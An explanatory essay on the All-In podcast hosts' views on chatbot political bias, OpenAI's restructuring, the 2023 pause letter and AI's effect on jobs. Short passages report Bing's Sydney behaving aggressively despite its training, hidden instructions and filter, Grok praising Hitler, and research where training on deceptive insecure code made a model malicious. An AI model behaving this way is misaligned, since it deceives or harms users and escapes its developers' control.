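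If Perault is right, people can sue OpenAI when ChatGPT makes false and damaging claims about them. They cannot sue it for ChatGPT's refusal to praise Trump, because no general law requires a chatbot to be even-handed. By the hosts' own reasoning about YouTube, the threat of lawsuits would also make chatbots refuse more often.

### The complaint about OpenAI's change of form

The hosts also objected to how OpenAI had changed. It began as a nonprofit that meant to share its research, and Musk was an early donor. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money. Summify records both criticism of the change and admiration for the "brilliance" with which Altman carried it out. The hosts compared OpenAI with the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which set up a company to handle its income from Google.

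The hosts discussed this in more detail a year later, after Musk had sued OpenAI. In All-In's *E169*, Sacks set out Musk's case that OpenAI had taken his donation of more than $40 million for one purpose and used it for another. Palihapitiya was more worried about tax, because if OpenAI could start as a charity and turn into a business, other founders would copy it. The hosts also noted that Mozilla's employees got no shares and its profits went back to the foundation, while OpenAI's staff had become rich.

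Friedberg defended OpenAI, arguing that a nonprofit can own part of a business. His example was the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, where his sister works. It put about $100 million into a company developing a drug for the disease and later sold its interest for $3.3 billion. He also argued that OpenAI needed billions that donors would never have provided. His two tests were whether the nonprofit still held a meaningful share and whether it still did charitable work. Palihapitiya guessed that the nonprofit held between 5% and 20%. It had about 26% after the restructuring of October 2025, which supports Friedberg's defense on the first test.

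The old nonprofit structure would have done little to address Sacks's worry. A nonprofit's board is no more accountable to the public than a company's, and the same few people in San Francisco could have written the same rules. Open release would have made a bigger difference, because anyone who can download a model can retrain it to remove the rules they dislike, though they can also remove the ones that stop it from helping with a crime.

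### A company that could not control its chatbot

Sacks feared companies having too much power over what their chatbots say, but people who worked on AI safety looked at the same screenshots and worried that Microsoft had too little. On 15 February the safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected the worst examples in a post called *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). He was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI had trained the chatbot. He also raised what he called the scary hypothesis, that Bing used a larger model than ChatGPT and that such behaviour is harder to remove from larger models.

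He was right about the larger model, which was GPT-4. But when OpenAI released its own version in March, after about six months of work on safety, it behaved far better than Sydney. This suggests that Sydney's behavior came more from hurried training than from the model's size. Scott had told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but a user in India had complained about a rude chatbot named "Sidney" on Microsoft's own support forum in November 2022, more than two months before the launch. The AI researcher Gary Marcus drew attention to the complaint.

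Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, was calmer. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* (2023) he wrote that the chatbot itself was no threat to the world. It bothered him that companies were racing to build ever larger systems with very little idea of what was going on inside them. Roose also feared what might come next, that later systems would learn to persuade people to do harm and might eventually act on their own.

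Sacks's theory cannot explain Sydney. Nobody at Microsoft wanted its search engine to tell a columnist to leave his wife, and a company with complete control over its chatbot would not have had to limit conversations to five exchanges. The "layer" was three separate controls: training, a page of hidden instructions, and a filter that deleted messages. In Roose's conversation, the training and instructions failed, and the filter deleted messages only after they had appeared on the screen.

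The safety writers had little to offer on the poems. They were asking how to make a model follow its developer's intentions, and progress on that will not reassure somebody who thinks those intentions are biased. If the research succeeds, Sacks's problem gets worse, because the chatbot will reliably follow whoever writes its instructions.

Grok's behavior in July 2025 needs both explanations. After xAI changed Grok's instructions to make it less politically correct, it began praising Hitler. The company had made a political choice about what its chatbot should say and then could not control the result.

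### From the podcast to an executive order

Two weeks later, on 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke AI". Calacanis had predicted in E116 that politicians would take up AI bias in "three, four, five years", and the Trump administration's response came from the co-host he was talking to. The Biden White House had already taken up the issue in October 2022, when it published principles against discrimination by algorithms.

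The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else. Under the definition of neutrality quoted by Axios (2025), models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". National security systems can be exempt.

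That last condition on developers is close to Palihapitiya's proposal in E116 that a chatbot may have a political leaning as long as users can see it. The order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), also lets companies show that they comply by disclosing their hidden instructions and test results, without handing over the model. One of its examples of bias is an AI that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, evidently a reference to Gemini.

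Axios reported that Sacks and Krishnan designed the order, and that Sacks told reporters the government's purchasing agency would write the standard into contracts. A photograph in Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) shows Trump displaying a signed order at a Washington summit that All-In co-hosted. In the podcast's episode the following week, *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*, a co-host congratulated Sacks on "your EO", and Sacks said the signing of the order was probably his favourite moment of the summit.

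Sacks had help from Chris Rufo, a conservative activist known for campaigning against diversity programmes. Sacks thanked him in public, and Rufo replied that he had helped to "identify DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems", according to The American Bazaar. The complaint in 2023 was that a few unelected people with one political outlook were deciding what a chatbot could say. Now an unelected adviser and an activist had helped decide what counts as ideology, and DEI is the only dogma named in the order's definition of neutrality. Sacks could fairly answer that the order is public and that a court or a later president can overturn it, while OpenAI's rules in early 2023 were largely secret.

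Experts quoted by Route Fifty warned that the order could have a chilling effect on free speech. The order is limited to government purchases, but training a large model is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust the model it sells to everybody. The order could therefore influence answers that the government has no power to regulate directly.

By May 2026 Sacks had left the post of AI czar and was making a new version of the argument. "If you teach the AI to lie", he said in an interview reported in Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'*, it can also lie "about what it's doing". This turns a political complaint into a safety one, and some evidence supports the general mechanism. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user, and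 it began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. But declining to write a poem about Trump is not a lie, and nobody has shown that a political slant spreads in the same way.

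## The pause letter, AGI and jobs

The hosts spent 26 minutes of E122 on AGI, the pause letter and jobs. They seem to have treated the letter mostly as news about other people's fears, and none of them is known to have backed a pause. They said much more about jobs, and they disagreed about them.

### What the signers wanted

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and for governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for permanent changes, including regulators for AI and legal liability for the harm AI causes.

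The signers wanted a pause mainly because, they said, laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. They asked whether society should let machines spread propaganda, do all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and perhaps one day replace people, and they did not want unelected technology executives to decide. The Future of Life Institute's letter also quoted OpenAI's February statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, to which the signers replied, "That point is now."

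The pause letter called for only a partial halt to AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which came out on the same day as E122, explained that research in general could continue and existing products could stay on the market. Only a few companies would have to stop anything. But the limit would have been hard to apply. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so a competitor could not tell whether its own next model would be larger. The FAQs also refer to "larger" models where the letter refers to "more powerful" ones, but a small model with better data and training can outperform a large one.

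The letter is dated 22 March, but the press did not report it until 28 and 29 March. The institute had probably put the text online and collected signatures before announcing it. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the day Bengio and hundreds of others signed, but that may only be the day the letter was publicised. Bengio founded Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and is one of the most cited researchers in the field. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers that day, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

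Musk's signature attracted suspicion because he had registered a new AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March. The letter's terms would have let a newcomer train models up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI paused. But Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so a pause might have had little effect on it at first. No laboratory announced a pause, and Musk later said that he had never expected anyone to agree to one.

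### AGI and the pause in E122

Summify's *E122* (2023) lists Musk, Wozniak and researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the signers mentioned in the episode, and describes the letter as a sign of anxiety about losing control to autonomous machines. It does not attribute a view for or against a pause to any host. All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E122* (2023) names the hosts in covering their argument about jobs, but does not mention the pause. On this evidence, Calacanis, Friedberg, Palihapitiya and Sacks all avoided a clear position, since at least one of these summaries would probably have mentioned a strong endorsement or rejection of the letter.

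Sacks and Calacanis had a personal reason to be careful, since rejecting the pause would have meant disagreeing with Musk in public. None of the four hosts had an obvious financial reason to fear a pause, because the start-ups they invested in could keep paying to use models already on the market.

The hosts also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build a better AI, which then does the same job faster. If the first improved version takes a year to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) never exceeds two years, however many versions are built. If each version takes as long as the last, progress continues at a steady pace. The argument therefore depends on whether the steps get shorter. Faster programming alone may not shorten them, because laboratories also need chips, electricity and time to run experiments.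 Summify does not record which hosts expected the steps to get shorter.

If they do get shorter, people have less time to react at each step, which is a good argument for agreeing on rules early but a weaker one for a pause of exactly six months.

Two weeks later, in E124, the hosts discussed AutoGPT, a free program that lets GPT models write their own prompts. The user sets a goal, and the program breaks it into tasks, works through them and revises the list as it goes. According to TubeGraph, a developer had it plan a child-friendly wine-tasting trip in Healdsburg, California, and it found a venue with a lawn for bocce and drew up a schedule and a budget. The program was a step towards autonomy but not self-improvement, because running it did not change the underlying model.

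In the last segment of E122, the hosts turned from AGI to the RESTRICT Act, a Senate bill presented as a response to the Chinese-owned app TikTok. All-In Podcast Summary reports that Sacks called the bill the "biggest bait and switch" from Washington, that Friedberg feared for the open internet, and that the group agreed it went too far. Their reaction suggests that they would probably also have been suspicious of a government-imposed moratorium, which would have given the same government power over what AI companies may train.

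### The objections that week

Some critics thought the signers had asked for far too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for two decades, argued in Time magazine on 29 March for an indefinite, worldwide halt. He expected a superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone. If he was right, a six-month pause would be far too short, because nobody knew how to make such a system safe. The best reply is that a short pause would have tested whether laboratories and governments could agree on anything.

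Others thought the letter was about the wrong dangers. It had cited work by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who replied on 31 March that it drew attention to imaginary future minds and away from the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar complaint. But a regulator can deal with both kinds of harm, and the signers had also asked for regulators.

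Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, called the moratorium a terrible idea. He thought it would hold back useful work in education and medicine, and that only governments could enforce it. Some opponents added that China would catch up. In E124 the hosts made that argument about regulation in general, and one speaker estimated that six months in AI might be worth ten to twelve years in other technologies. If that were even roughly true, a country that paused alone would lose a lot of ground, but a lot could also go wrong in the six months before anybody had written any rules.

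A pause would not have helped with job losses, the harm the hosts discussed at greatest length. GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney were already on sale, and companies could have kept using them to replace workers.

### Human judgment and new work

All-In's *E122* links to a Reddit post by a 3D artist at a small games company. The artist wrote that making a character with Midjourney took two or three days instead of several weeks, and that the work now consisted mostly of writing prompts and touching up the results. The artist still had the job, though Summify describes this as an artist losing their role. They had lost the part of the job they loved, which fits the letter's phrase about "fulfilling" jobs.

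The hosts compared Midjourney with Kai's Power Tools, a set of Photoshop plugins from the 1990s that automated elaborate visual effects. The comparison understates how much Midjourney automates. It can produce a picture from a sentence, while somebody using Kai's Power Tools still had to make or choose the picture.

Palihapitiya thought this difference made AI new. All-In Podcast Summary reports him as saying that no earlier technology could replace human judgment in "closed-loop" systems, such as medical diagnosis. In a closed loop, a system makes a decision, finds out whether it was right and uses the result to improve. Tractors replaced muscle and spreadsheets replaced arithmetic, but a person still decided what to do. If AI can decide too, it may also be able to do the new jobs that people would otherwise move into.

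A second link in the show notes leads to a story that seems to support him. A man gave GPT-4 his sick dog's blood test results after a vet couldn't diagnose the problem. GPT-4 suggested a kind of anaemia that the first vet had missed, another vet confirmed it, and the dog recovered. But the owner still needed a vet to test the idea and treat the dog, so the story also shows how AI can make an expert more useful.

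Sacks replied that higher productivity would create opportunities as well as destroy jobs. His blog post on how AI start-ups could obtain data was a small example. He said GPT-4 had made the writing much faster, but he still chose the subject and decided what to keep.

Sacks's argument depends on how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. At the same wages, the 50% productivity gain the hosts had quoted for programmers cuts the labour cost of a piece of software by a third. If customers then want 50% more software, the industry needs as many programmers as before. If they want twice as much, it needs a third more, and if they want only 20% more, a fifth of the programmers have to find other work. Demand for software has grown enormously as it has become cheaper, so Sacks's optimism about software was reasonable. It is less reasonable for tax returns, since people don't file more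 of them when the price falls.

In E111 the hosts had reportedly also talked about a "conductor economy", in which people direct AI systems as a conductor directs an orchestra. The idea is attractive, but an orchestra has one conductor for dozens of players, so most people could do this kind of work only if there were many more projects to direct.

Friedberg took a position between the other two. He compared AI with earlier technological transitions but accepted that it had unique capabilities. The usual example of such a transition is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. Nearly everyone found other work, but the change was spread over a century.

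The speed of job losses also matters in Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*, in which the bank's economist Joseph Briggs forecasts that AI will displace 9% of workers over ten years. He expects this to raise unemployment by less than one percentage point in any year, and expects new jobs to absorb the displaced workers eventually. His unemployment forecast leaves very little room for faster displacement, because 9% over ten years is already 0.9% of workers a year if spread evenly. If half of the losses came in two years, an average of 2.25% of workers would lose their jobs in each of those years.

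The hosts were still arguing about judgment in E124. According to TubeGraph, one view was that it would remain "defensible ground for decades", while the other was that AI agents would soon choose things such as databases and cloud services based on cost and efficiency, without human biases.

### What has happened to jobs since

In E122 the hosts said that Accenture, Cognizant and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which do programming and other computer work for large companies, might be among the first firms to replace white-collar workers with AI. TCS announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff, although its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch rather than AI. Accenture's staff grew from about 740,000 when the hosts recorded E122 to about 780,000 in the summer of 2025. So far, the evidence from these companies does not support a forecast of rapid displacement.

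Medical diagnosis has not followed the pattern Palihapitiya's example suggests either. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) found that American radiology programmes offered a record number of training places that year, although hospitals could choose among hundreds of approved AI products for reading scans. Radiologists do a lot besides reading scans, and insurers and regulators often require a doctor. An AI can therefore be good at the central judgment in a job without replacing the person who does it.

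Studies of whole labour markets have mixed results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in total employment. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to a November report by Head Topics on a Statistics Canada study, which found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring.

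Sacks and Friedberg were therefore right about the first three and a half years, at least about total employment. The Stanford result is a serious warning, but it does not fit Palihapitiya's theory very well. Employers value experienced workers for their judgment, and beginners do more of the routine work, so an AI that mainly replaced judgment should hurt older workers at least as much as younger ones. Another possible explanation is that companies find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, so young workers suffer first whatever AI replaces. The studies do not settle which explanation is right, and AI has improved so much since 2023 that past employment figures are a poor guide to the next few years.

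Palihapitiya now sounds more like Sacks did in 2023. In an interview that Axios (2026) reported in June, he said that the AI job apocalypse made an "incredible headline" but ignored history, and that new technology changes what people do without making them irrelevant. This does not strictly contradict what he said in E122, since AI could replace judgment in some tasks and still leave plenty of work. But his argument now relies on AI's similarity to earlier technologies, when in 2023 he had stressed the differences. StationLM's *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026) describes the hosts as still arguing, a few weeks before that interview, over whether AI would destroy jobs or create them.

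### From an AI regulator to "doomers"

On 14 April 2023, two weeks after E122, Palihapitiya called for an AI regulator, and the notes from All-In (2023) show that the hosts discussed the question for 35 minutes. Summify's *E124* reports that he wanted a body like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines in the United States. Its experts would watch a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system, before its maker could release it. He was worried about misuse, and the hosts discussed ChaosGPT, a tongue-in-cheek version of AutoGPT with the goal of destroying humanity. Sacks and Friedberg thought it was too early to regulate. Opponents pointed out that there was no agreed test for a safe model and that criminals would run their programs elsewhere. Palihapitiya's plan was close to the letter's call for regulators, but he wanted to control release, while the signers wanted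 to pause training. Control at release can work against criminals who need access to a model, but it comes too late if the model is dangerous while its maker is still training or testing it.

By May 2025 Sacks was in the White House, and the show had become openly hostile to people who warned about AI. An episode title from the end of that month includes the phrases "AI Doom vs Boom" and "EA Cult Returns". EA is effective altruism, a movement that has financed much of the research on AI safety. In October, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", which means getting rules written to suit one's own company. The same charge came up on the show in May 2026, when, according to StationLM's summary, the hosts thought Anthropic might be promoting "AI doomerism" while building what it saw as a "digital deity". The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford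 to comply with rules that would ruin a start-up, but it does not explain why Anthropic would slow itself down. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. No other company joined the delay, which was about a quarter as long as the pause the signers had asked for.
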